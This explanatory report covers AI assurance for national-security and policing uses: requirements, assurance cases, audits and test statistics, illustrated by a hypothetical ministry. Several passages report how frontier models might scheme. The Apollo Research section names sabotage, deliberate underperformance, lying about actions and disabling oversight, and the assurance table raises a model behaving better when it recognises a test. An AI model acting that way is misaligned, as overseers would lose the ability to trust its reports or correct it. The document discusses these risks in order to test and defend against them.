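# Assurance systems for high-stakes AI: how they are built, and how they balance national control with international cooperation

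## What an assurance system does and who relies on it

An assurance system is the set of requirements, tests, examiners and decisions that gives people who did not build an AI system good grounds to rely on it or refuse it. The term comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*, and people in cyber security and quality management also use it. Governments need such systems for AI because armed forces, intelligence agencies and police increasingly buy their most capable systems from private companies, often foreign ones, and cannot inspect the internal workings of what they buy.

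In a hypothetical case, the interior ministry of a mid-sized country receives about 10,000 intelligence reports a day from police forces, border posts, informants and allied services. Its officers can read only a fraction of them closely on the day they arrive. The ministry wants to buy a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to read and write) from a foreign company and use it to sort the reports into urgent and routine. A domestic firm would connect the model to the ministry's software and maintain it.

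Before relying on the model, the ministry has to find out how many warnings of an attack the model would put in the routine pile, whether it would misfile a larger share of those written in a minority language, and whether someone who knows that a machine reads the reports could word one so that it gets misfiled. The ministry's lawyers will want to know whether the law that let the police collect a report also lets a foreign company's software process it. Someone should also ask where the reports go afterwards, who else uses the model, and whether the ministry will still have access to it next year.

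No one can answer all of this alone. The developer knows how it trained the model but has never seen the ministry's reports. The ministry's officers know those reports but cannot examine the model's internals. A testing institute in the developer's country may have examined the model closely, but it will have looked for the dangers that concern its own country.

### What assurance covers

The most useful definition for such a case comes from Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, a study for which they interviewed 28 people in government, industry and academia. For them, assurance is the whole collection of processes that people use to evaluate and communicate, again and again over a system's life, how far the system meets three conditions:

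- it does everything its makers promise, and nothing it should not do;
- it fits the values of the organisation that deploys it, and established ethical principles;
- it is lawful, and suits the particular setting.

The ministry can check each promised function, but the second half of the first condition is harder to check because no one can list everything the model should not do. The other two conditions cover failures that a performance test would miss. A model that treats a person's religion as a sign of urgency might sort messages accurately and still break the ministry's rules. Software that is lawful for sorting customer emails may be unlawful for sorting intercepted messages.

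Assurance comes in degrees. Powell and Oswald's interviewees agreed that it does not eliminate risk, set rigid rules for developers or rank systems by score. Some national security officials have stopped using the word "assurance" because it can create false confidence when nobody states the remaining risk.

### Five terms that people confuse

An *evaluation* is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, British police went to the National Physical Laboratory for independent tests of accuracy and bias when they rolled out live facial recognition, which compares faces in a passing crowd with a watch list (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*). Such tests measure error rates, but whether the police should accept those rates is a separate judgement.

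*Verification* means checking another party's claim without relying on that party's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer's figure for the computing power used to train a model. The ministry would also have claims to verify, such as the supplier's promise that no report ever leaves the ministry's servers.

An *audit* is an independent examination of a developer's claims, systems and practices that uses non-public information, and it usually includes both evaluation and verification. In a financial audit, for example, accountants read company ledgers that outsiders never see and then publish an opinion. Brundage and colleagues want similar audits for developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. They also propose a scale for how much confidence each audit can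 support.

*Certification* is a formal statement by an examiner that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. For example, a company can obtain a certificate that it manages its AI work in line with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. Because that certificate concerns the company's management, it is not evidence that a particular model sorts intelligence reports well, though a buyer could easily mistake it for that.

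*Accreditation* is formal recognition that an examiner is competent. When the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, was piloting accreditation for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

The checker's interests also matter. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, separates checks by the provider (first-party), by someone with a user's interest in what is being checked (second-party), and by someone independent of the provider who has no such interest (third-party). A consultant the developer hires and controls still counts as first-party. The ministry, as the buyer, is second-party. Under this vocabulary, only a third party can certify, so the ministry's own tests, however good, do not count as certification.

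### From requirement to withdrawal

An assurance system is a chain of steps, and the ministry's purchase goes through each one. The first is a **requirement**, which ISO/IEC defines as a stated need or expectation. "Accurate sorting" is too vague to test. Suppose the ministry writes instead that the model must send at least 98 of every 100 urgent reports to the urgent pile, and no more than 5 of every 100 routine ones. If 20 of the day's 10,000 reports are urgent, a model that just meets both limits will miss, on average, two urgent reports every five days. It will also put about 500 routine reports a day in the urgent pile, alongside about 20 urgent ones. The ministry should decide whether it can accept these errors before it sees any test results.

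The supplier then makes a **claim** that the model catches 99 urgent reports in 100. The claim means little unless the supplier specifies the model version, languages and instructions it covers. The **evidence** for it may be a test on news articles, because the supplier has no access to secret reports. In that case, the supplier could report the figure honestly and the ministry could still learn little from it about how the model would perform in its own work.

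So an **examiner**, a person or body that did not build the system, repeats the test on old reports that the supplier has never seen, including several hundred that officers now know were urgent. The ministry then makes a **decision**. ISO/IEC uses that word only for the conclusion about whether the evidence demonstrates that the system meets the requirement. The ministry's decision is broader. A senior official may turn down a model that passed, perhaps because no one could explain its choices in court, or accept one that narrowly failed, on condition that officers skim the routine pile every evening. One of Powell and Oswald's interviewees thought the key difficulty was deciding where to set the threshold for acceptable risk.

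The findings then become outdated as the developer updates the model or a new conflict fills the reports with place names that were not in the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. For the ministry, **monitoring** could mean that officers reread a random sample of the routine pile each week and that the contract requires the supplier to announce changes in advance.

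**Withdrawal** is the last link. An examiner can revoke or suspend a certificate. Similarly, the ministry needs an official with the authority to switch the model off and enough officers who still know how to sort by hand. If it has neither, it can record failures through monitoring but cannot remedy them.

### Who knows what

The people along this chain hold different pieces of the picture.

| Party | In the ministry's case | What it knows that the others do not |
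|---|---|---|
| Developer | The foreign company that trained the model | Training data and methods, internal test results (bad ones included), planned changes |
| Supplier | The domestic firm that installs and maintains it | How the parts fit together, where each part came from, who its other customers are |
| Deploying institution | The ministry | The reports, the daily workload, what a missed warning costs |
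| Examiner | A public testing institute or a private auditor | How the model compares with others it has examined |
| Regulator | The authority that oversees the ministry's use of data | How the law applies, and what goes wrong in other institutions |
| People affected | Anyone whom a report names | Whether the report about them is true, and what happened to them afterwards |

These gaps persist partly because some of the parties gain from them. Powell and Oswald observe that suppliers tend to promote their product when they should be explaining its limits, and cite trade secrets when customers press them. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders who work from published material can rarely tell whether a developer softened or withheld a bad result. In *Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen remarks that most organisations that buy frontier AI understand less about how the model behaves than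 about their office furniture supply chains. The remark is a jibe, not a measurement, but the interviews in the British studies suggest something similar. Suppliers lack information too, and told Powell and Oswald that governments do not give them specific enough requirements.

There is also a risk that no party takes responsibility for the system. An approval board may hesitate to sign for a system that none of its members understands as a whole, and the board and the supplier may each assume that the other has done a check that neither has done.

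### What makes a use high-stakes

A use of AI is clearly high-stakes if it could cause severe or irreversible harm. Karner and colleagues' interviewees in British defence, security and policing cited miscarriages of justice, loss of life and irreparable loss of public trust. If the ministry's model obscures a warning, correcting the error later does not help the people already harmed.

Secrecy also makes checking harder, though less obviously. When a shop's chatbot misbehaves, customers complain, journalists write about it and the shop fixes it. The ministry cannot publish its reports or error rates, so it loses this free and rather effective form of checking. Secrecy also weakens formal checking. Karner and colleagues found that police forces unable to describe their needs to the open market rely on the same few companies that already hold security clearance.

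Finally, people named in an intelligence report cannot opt out of the model's use, whereas a customer who distrusts a bank's software can change banks. The people in the report did not choose the model and probably do not know that the report exists, so they cannot point out errors, such as being confused with a cousin. They are in the bottom row of the table and hold some of the best evidence of error, but in this setting it almost never reaches the ministry. Powell and Oswald's interviewees suggested using invented scenarios to consult the public when real operations must stay secret. That could help with policy but would not reveal mistakes in individual reports.

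### Sovereignty and the central trade-off

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to decide which AI it uses, on what terms, and whether it can keep using it. Politicians often use the term more broadly, to mean a national industry that makes everything from chips to chatbots. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, considers that impossible for most countries and proposes a more modest test of whether the state can still switch providers, impose conditions and adapt the technology. Figures reported by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?* support his view. They report that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by between two and three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

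In June 2026 several governments learned what the last part of the definition means in practice. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. By 30 June the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Even with a flawless test report on either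 model, the interior ministry would still have had to sort by hand for more than two weeks.

A state in the ministry's position would find it expensive to do all the checking itself, and parts of the work may be impossible. Karner and colleagues found that British intelligence agencies do most of their checking in-house because they started early and had the skills. British defence is short of both expertise and secure computing, and several interviewees called outside help "critical". Most interior ministries would start with fewer resources than the UK, which has, by its own government's account, the third-largest AI market in the world. Even a state with enough money could not inspect the training data if the foreign developer refused to show it.

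The alternative is to rely on other people's checks, and therefore on their competence, candour and continued goodwill. Each is open to doubt. The UK government's roadmap found the quality of services on the British assurance market unclear, and no existing certificate of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited body. Nguyen notes that independent evaluators get much of their money from the laboratories whose models they evaluate. A foreign government's institute does not depend on that funding, but it may have reason to keep quiet about a flaw that its own intelligence service finds useful. Continued goodwill is also uncertain, since the order of June 2026 made no exception for allies.

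A state can also take a middle course, borrowing one part of a check and doing another part itself. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) points out that governments dislike revealing what their systems can do, but that they can exchange testing methods without doing so, because a method for testing one neural network often works on another. The ministry could take an ally's test procedure, run it on its own old reports and rely only on its own results. It could not do the same for the developer's training records, which only an examiner with inside access can read, so it would have to decide whose word to accept. No examiner can test whether the ministry will still have the model next year.

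## Setting requirements and arguing that they are met

Before anyone can check the interior ministry's model, the ministry has to state requirements specific enough that evidence could show the model fails them. Its limits on missed urgent reports and wrongly flagged routine ones are already specific enough. But the ministry also wants the model to be fair to speakers of the minority language and to stay within the law, and an examiner would not know what to measure to check either requirement.

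### Why "fair" and "lawful" are hard to test

Suppose 8,000 of the day's 10,000 reports are in the majority language, 18 of them urgent, and 2,000 are in the minority language, 2 of them urgent. One official takes "fair" to mean that the model makes errors at the same rate in both languages. A model that catches 98 per cent of urgent reports and wrongly flags 5 per cent of routine ones in each language would meet this definition.

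Another official thinks an urgent flag should be equally likely to be correct in both languages. If p is the share of reports that are urgent, c the share of urgent reports that the model catches, and f the share of routine reports that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged reports that are urgent is cp ÷ (cp + f(1 − p)). This is about 1 in 24 for the majority language and about 1 in 52 for the minority language. The ministry could equalise these shares by cutting wrong flags in the minority language to about 2.2 per cent of routine reports, but then the error rates would differ and the first official would object. As long as p differs between the languages and the model wrongly flags any reports, no setting satisfies both officials, so someone in the ministry has to make a political choice between them.

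Official definitions of fairness are of limited help. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, divides fairness into fair data, fair design and fair outcomes, according to Powell and Oswald. This gives a project team three places to look for unfairness, but it doesn't specify which error rates have to match.

"Lawful" is also difficult, because whether British agencies may intrude on someone's privacy depends partly on whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, which a lawyer has to judge in context. The ministry can still turn parts of the question into checks, such as whether a filter blocks reports that the software has no legal authority to process, and whether logs record who has read what. But the software could pass all these checks and the scheme as a whole could still be disproportionate.

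A government can also make a vague term binding without specifying how to measure it. Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* reports that since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to write "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models, and can terminate a contract for a breach. A supplier and an agency could both sign in good faith and later find that they measure neutrality differently.

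Even a measurable requirement can be hard to trace through the software. Engineers normally break a requirement into smaller ones until they can match each to a piece of code. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) warns that with machine learning, this often fails at the lowest level. No line of code corresponds to "recognise a threat", because the model learned that behaviour from data. Developers must therefore show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. The interior ministry cannot do this for a foreign model whose training data it has never seen, so it must rely more on tests of the finished product.

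### The CETaS framework

Powell and Oswald wrote their study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They found that three governance problems stop British national security bodies from deciding which outside systems to use: the bodies know less than the sellers, the sellers have commercial reasons for secrecy, and nobody has settled who should carry out which check.

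Their answer centres on an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and call them safety cases when the claim concerns safety. Powell and Oswald compared three ways of writing one for AI. A model card, a short factsheet about a single model, is easy to complete and compare, but it tends to mix claims with evidence. A system card covers all the components and how they work together. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was long and loosely structured, and Powell and Oswald thought readers could easily accept its evidence without seeing what was missing. A full argument, usually drawn as a flowchart, ties each piece of evidence to a claim, but it takes a lot of work and every one looks different.

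They settled on a system card with fixed headings, which becomes the assurance case once people have filled it in.

| Part of the card | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Summary | The system's purpose, the people who complete and review the card, the main concerns |
| Mission and law | Users, permitted and forbidden uses, alternatives without AI, legal powers |
| Supply chain | Who built each part, the origin of data, chips and computing power, the supplier's other customers |
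| Performance and security | Test results by group, reasons for choosing those tests, attempted attacks, remaining weaknesses |
| Ethics | Evidence on fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy |
| Future checks | Staff training, monitoring, ways to report errors, dates for updates and reviews |

The agency completes the part on mission and law without the supplier. The two should complete the other parts together, ideally through someone at the supplier with security clearance. If the supplier refuses to reveal where its training data came from and the contract does not require it to, the agency fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

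People can still give poor answers on a form with good headings. One official told Powell and Oswald that people could simply write down an opinion on a model card. Powell and Oswald therefore wanted companion guidance with a short list of approved tests and assessments, advice on choosing between them, and completed examples. They left this guidance for others to write, so the published framework lists the subjects a supplier should cover but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

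**Reviewers** should be people who did not fill in the card. Interviewees wanted technical, legal and ethical expertise, along with someone close to the work, and one suggested a board to advise a senior official. They also favoured site visits and independent test results. Most did not regard outside oversight bodies as essential, although one warned that an internal assessor risks "marking your own homework favourably". Powell and Oswald suggest seconding reviewers from industry, which would add skills but could create a conflict of interest.

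**Contracts** matter because a reviewer cannot assess what the supplier withholds. Powell and Oswald propose terms that would let the agency carry out audits and spot checks, and would require the supplier to disclose test results on bias and accuracy, report faults and fix them. The contract could also limit the supplier's use of the agency's data to improve its own products. When harm occurs, someone should preserve a time-stamped copy of the system. If the interior ministry missed a warning because the system misfiled a report, investigators could then run that report through the same version. The City of Amsterdam has already published clauses that can require a supplier to explain an individual decision, and the European Commission has published others for use with the EU AI Act. However, a mid-sized ministry may struggle to get a large foreign developer to agree to any of these terms.

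### What British institutions do now

Karner and colleagues carried out 15 interviews for CETaS and Imperial College London between August and October 2025 and found very uneven practice. The interviews were few and mostly with officials describing their own field, so they cannot show how many agencies use the 2024 framework or whether it prevents errors. They are better evidence of where officials see gaps.

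The intelligence agencies are furthest ahead. GCHQ built Bailo, a central store for models and their model cards, and released the software for others to use. Each card goes through a technical review and a policy review, so a model that performs well can still fail because its proposed use breaks a rule. Powell and Oswald borrowed from Bailo, which was already running when they wrote. One official said the national security sector generally did assurance well, and described standard question sets, ethics panels and model cards.

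In defence, interviewees spoke of "pockets of excellence" in testing generally, but called AI assurance "nascent". One said colleagues saw it as standing still and thinking while others ran towards delivery. The UK Ministry of Defence's main rules for AI are in JSP 936. Each large branch of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and each use of AI gets a risk rating that determines who must approve it. The branch can approve uses with minor or moderate risks itself, while those with critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to ministers.

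The rating reflects the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. This is a weakness because a team that overestimates its safeguards will rate the risk too low and send the decision to someone too junior.

Several of the directive's rules would suit the interior ministry. AI from outside must meet the same standard of confidence as AI built in-house, and if a supplier's evidence falls short, the buyer may have to produce its own. Before using a foreign system, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. Some systems may be so unpredictable, or so hard to trace back to their requirements, that the armed forces must not adopt them. The directive also lets a team make its case by showing that the AI poses no greater risk than the person or technology it replaces.

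The Ministry of Defence describes all this as an "ideal end state", and many of the supporting tools are still in development. Karner and colleagues' interviewees found the directive useful for starting conversations but wanted more detail. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon regards as an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence. Procurement is a separate weakness. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have sped up British defence procurement without adapting it to AI, and that judging whether an AI system works as intended requires specialist expertise.

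Police forces have no common process. When Karner and colleagues spoke to them, some were setting up an advisory panel and planning to try out an interim one. Forces also differ in how much risk they will accept, so two forces could reach opposite decisions about the same product from the same evidence. Across all three sectors, some buyers assume that any system on sale to government has already been through assurance, and a force that assumes this will not ask for an assurance case.

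### American rules, and a proposal for stricter tests

The American rules for civilian agencies depend on a single category, "high-impact" AI. ML Strategies (2025) summarises this as AI whose output is the basis for decisions about matters such as civil rights, privacy, employment, credit and safety. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to such AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document compliance, and must publicly disclose any waivers, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. If an agency cannot reduce the risks adequately, it must stop using the system.

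The approach has survived a change of government. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' versions to the same decade of advocacy, and both versions require safeguards before use. Agencies were still applying the high-risk category in August 2026, when, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside it. Employment is on the list of sensitive subjects, so the outcome depends on whether the AI's output is "the basis" for a decision or merely supports one, a distinction at least as hard to define as fairness.

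The memorandum does not cover AI inside national security systems, so it might not apply to a tool for sorting intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security, the closest American counterpart to an interior ministry, has its own directive. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), the October 2026 version lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, even for prohibited uses. Outsiders get much less assurance from a requirement that one official can waive, however precisely it is worded.

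Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes to make two existing American principles, reliability and governability, testable. A model is reliable if it tends to behave as its developers and users intend, and governable if they can control it and, if necessary, disengage it. Apollo is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them or its true abilities. Reliability tests would look for models that sabotage a task, deliberately underperform, lie about their actions or try to disable oversight. Because these tests could miss scheming, governability tests would check whether the safeguards could contain a model that schemed undetected.

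Under this proposal, agencies would write down the results they expect before testing begins. They would test the model first in a controlled environment, then in real but low-stakes work with unclassified information, and gradually move it to more sensitive work. If anything worrying appeared, they would return the model to the controlled environment. Until new guidance arrives, defence and homeland security agencies could put acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes.

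Apollo itself tests models for scheming, so it stands to benefit from demand for such tests. Some of its concerns also matter less for a model that can only sort text than for one that can run programs or send messages. Deliberate misfiling would still matter to the interior ministry, so the ministry's assurance case should cover it.

### The ministry's assurance case

The case starts with a **top claim**. The ministry might claim that version 4.1 of the model, running on the ministry's own servers, is fit to sort reports in both languages until 30 June, provided that officers reread 500 randomly chosen reports from the routine pile each week. If the version changes or the rereading stops, the claim no longer covers the ministry's use of the model.

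Six sub-claims support it. The figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model catches at least 98 per cent of urgent reports and wrongly flags at most 5 per cent of routine ones | In a test on 600 old urgent reports and 10,000 old routine ones, it missed 6 and wrongly flagged 400 | The 600 resemble all the urgent reports that arrive | Officers never noticed some kinds of urgent report |
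| 2. It treats the two languages fairly | In the same test, it missed about the same share of urgent reports in each | Equal miss rates are the right meaning of "fair" | A flag is less believable in the minority language, and this matters more |
| 3. The law permits it to process every report it receives | A legal opinion, a filter for restricted reports, access logs | Police record the legal basis of each report correctly | A mislabelled report gets past the filter |
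| 4. Outsiders cannot easily word a report so that the model misfiles it | Ten officers made 200 attempts and succeeded three times | Attackers get no more practice than the officers did | The developer sells the same model to the public, so attackers can practise for months |
| 5. It does not misfile reports deliberately, and could do little other harm | Tests for sabotage and underperformance; no internet access | It behaves at work as it does in tests | It recognises tests and behaves better in them |
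| 6. Officers would notice a failure and could carry on without the model | Weekly rereading; a two-day drill in sorting by hand | Rereading reveals errors, and no outage lasts much longer than the drill | Errors are too rare to show up, or access stops for weeks, as it did in June 2026 |

The whole table also depends on the assumption that these six sub-claims cover every serious way the model could fail. A reviewer should try to think of a serious failure that they miss.

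Sub-claim 1 looks strong, but the test behind it probably leaves out some urgent reports. The model caught 99 per cent of the 600 urgent reports in the test, which beats the requirement, and we will assume that 600 are enough for a sound test. But the test includes only reports that somebody once recognised as urgent, and officers have never had time to read everything closely. They probably noticed the reports that named a weapon or a target and overlooked some that only hinted at one.

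Suppose that of the 20 urgent reports that arrive each day, officers would recognise 12 and overlook 8. The model catches 99 per cent of the 12 but only 60 per cent of the 8, so it catches about 17 of the 20, or 83 per cent. The ministry is therefore missing more than three urgent reports a day, whereas the test result implied it would miss one every five days.

Sub-claim 1 is false even though every figure in the evidence column is still correct, so the top claim fails too. The comparison between languages used the same 600 reports, so it is also unreliable, especially if officers overlook more warnings in the minority language. The weekly rereading is unlikely to reveal the error quickly. The routine pile would contain about 23 missed warnings a week among some 67,000 reports, so a random sample of 500 would have roughly a one in six chance of including any. Even if the sample included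 one, the officer rereading it might overlook it for the same reason as before.

The ministry could repair the evidence by having officers closely reread old reports chosen at random. One report in every 500 is urgent, so they would need to read about 150,000 to find 300 urgent ones. Searching the archive for reports that hinted at known attacks would take less work, but it would find only warnings of plots that later came to light.

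Alternatively, the ministry could claim that the model misses fewer urgent reports than officers working alone. In this example, the officers overlook 8 in 20 and the model about 3. JSP 936 allows this kind of comparative argument, so the model could be worth using even though it fails the 98 per cent requirement. But the ministry would have to make that argument openly, and a senior official would have to accept about three missed warnings a day. If the ministry kept claiming 98 per cent, the official would be approving the model on the basis of performance it does not have.

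### Do assurance cases reveal problems or hide them?

The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence in its favour and list doubts they can already answer. Reviewers then see a long document and assume the system has been carefully analysed. Powell and Oswald warn that review can easily become rubber-stamping, and Karner and colleagues report that some people in defence and security may see assurance as a "box-ticking" exercise.

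Outside AI, a poorly prepared safety case has had lethal results. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

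AI suppliers already produce documents that could encourage the same habit. NOVA (2026), a supplier's compliance page for British defence buyers, rates the company's own product "moderate" for overall risk, which under JSP 936 keeps approval within a single branch. The rating may well be right, but a busy buyer could copy it into the form without assessing the risk separately, and the supplier would in effect have chosen who approves its product.

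Defenders reply that a structured argument shows assumptions that a test score leaves out. It did so in the ministry's case. If the supplier had reported only "99 per cent", few people would have asked where the 600 reports came from. With the assumption written beside the figure, any officer who knows how reports are read could challenge it. Powell and Oswald also found that structured arguments put more pressure on suppliers to support their claims with evidence.

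The reply works only if someone makes the challenge. The ministry could make that more likely by asking an experienced officer with no stake in the purchase to write the doubts column before seeing any results. Apollo suggests that agencies set their expectations in advance, which would also help, because a bad result is harder to explain away once the agency has written down what would count as one. Someone must also keep the case up to date. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, treats maintaining assurance during operations as a separate phase, after preparing and establishing it.

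Good reviewers may still disagree about whether to accept an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people who might use such cases for certification, identified the lack of objective criteria for accepting one as a basic problem. Ideally every auditor would reach the same result. At the ministry, one reviewer might reject the model because attackers can practise on the public version, while another might accept it because few attackers know that the ministry uses it. The official who has to decide can see this disagreement in the table, but the table doesn't show which reviewer is right.

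## Testing a system, and how much a test can show

Four of the six sub-claims in the interior ministry's assurance case rest on tests. The officers who tried to fool the model and those who ran it on old reports learned different things, and neither group could have found every kind of failure.

### Five kinds of test

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Tasks with known answers, such as old reports that officers have already sorted | A score, such as the share of urgent reports caught | Kinds of case that nobody included |
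| Adversarial testing | Inputs that skilled people write to make the system fail | The failures they found and the effort each took | Attacks that need more skill or time than the testers had |
| Test under changed conditions | The same tasks with one thing altered | The change in the score | Changes that nobody foresaw |
| Calibration test | The system's stated confidence in each answer, and the right answers | How closely confidence matches accuracy | Whether the answers are any use |
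| Field trial | Real work, under supervision | Errors, workload and results in practice | Errors that nobody notices |

A capability score can be too low if the model receives badly worded instructions, so testers adjust the wording and settings until they think they have seen its real ability. The score may also be too high because the test questions were in the model's training data or because it found the answers online during the test. Both warnings come from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government testing bodies, completed in July 2026.

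Adversarial testing mostly measures how much effort it takes to get past a system's safeguards. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for a general way round the safety rules of successive models. According to the UK government, the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between generations, but every system they tested remained vulnerable in some way. The ministry's officers fooled their model in 3 of 200 attempts, but attackers may succeed more than 1.5 per cent of the time, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can keep using it.

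The ministry could test the model under changed conditions by swapping the place names in its old reports and running the model on them again. If the score fell, the model had probably learned to react to certain towns and would do badly when a conflict began somewhere else.

Calibration matters if officers want to read the most likely warnings first. If a well-calibrated model rates 100 reports as 80 per cent likely to be urgent, about 80 of them will be. But only 20 of the day's 10,000 reports are urgent, so a model that rated every report 0.2 per cent likely to be urgent would also be perfectly calibrated, and its ratings would not help officers choose which reports to read first.

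Field trials can show whether a system is worth having. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial of live facial recognition that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system made one false match and led directly to no arrests. The false match rate was very low, but the return on the spending was poor. The figures cannot show whether any wanted people walked past unrecognised, which is the usual weakness of field trials.

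### What a clean result proves

The ministry's model missed 6 of 600 urgent reports, or 1 per cent, but its true miss rate could be higher, because it may have missed fewer in this sample by chance. The 95 per cent upper bound, the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with the result, is just under 2 per cent. That barely supports the ministry's claim that the model catches 98 per cent of urgent reports. A seventh miss would have raised the bound to about 2.2 per cent.

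Now suppose the system can also fail in a worse way, such as putting a report in the routine pile when it names a bomb and a time. The ministry wants this to happen at most once in 10,000 such reports. It runs n trials and sees no failure.

If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

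A failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in n trials more than 95 per cent of the time. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent, and supporting a claim that the rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The ministry receives about 20 urgent reports of all kinds a day, so 30,000 trials would require every report from more than four years. If one of those trials failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about 4.7/n, or one in 6,300.

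The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A tester might take 3,000 reports and reword each in ten ways to get 30,000 trials. If the model handles one version of a report correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly, so the extra versions add less evidence than new reports would. A standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each report and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how closely their results agree. At ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 trials count as about 5,500 independent ones and the bound is one in 1,800, while at ρ = 1 they count as 3,000 and the bound is one in 1,000.

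The trials must also resemble the real work. Suppose 1 per cent of these reports arrive as transcripts of phone calls and the test contained none. If the model fails on a tenth of the transcripts, its overall failure rate is at least one in 1,000, ten times what the ministry claims, and no number of further trials on written reports would reveal it. Three hundred trials on transcripts without a failure would cap the failure rate on transcripts at 1 per cent, and so cap what transcripts add to the overall rate at one in 10,000.

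A supplier can also spoil a test by correcting the model after each failure and rerunning the same trials. The model will eventually pass them all, whatever its true failure rate. The network tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of cases and take the final score from another, and describes using the same set for both as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

### A police test in full

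The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested NEC's NeoFace V4, the facial recognition software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. Mansfield (2023) described the method and results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*.

The software gives each passing face a similarity score against every photograph on a watch list, and alerts officers if a score exceeds a threshold. In July and August 2022, about 400 volunteers walked through the crowds at five real police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The volunteers, aged 12 to 76, were police cadets and extras from acting agencies. Each walked past the cameras about ten times and had a badge scanned after every walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when. The police left the volunteers off the live watch list to avoid interrupting the operation.

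The testers later replayed the video. To count correct recognitions, they used a list of the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 police custody images. To count false alerts, they used the custody images alone. That list was nearly 20 times longer than any the police had used, which made rare false alerts common enough to count. The testers then scaled the results down, assuming that a list one-tenth as long produces one-tenth as many false alerts. The custody images included equal numbers of women and men from three ethnic groups: Asian, Black and White.

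| Threshold | Volunteers on the list recognised | False alerts per pass, 178,000 images | Volunteers falsely matched: Asian / Black / White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 / 22 / 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.60 (default) | 85% | 0.25% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 / 0 / 0 |

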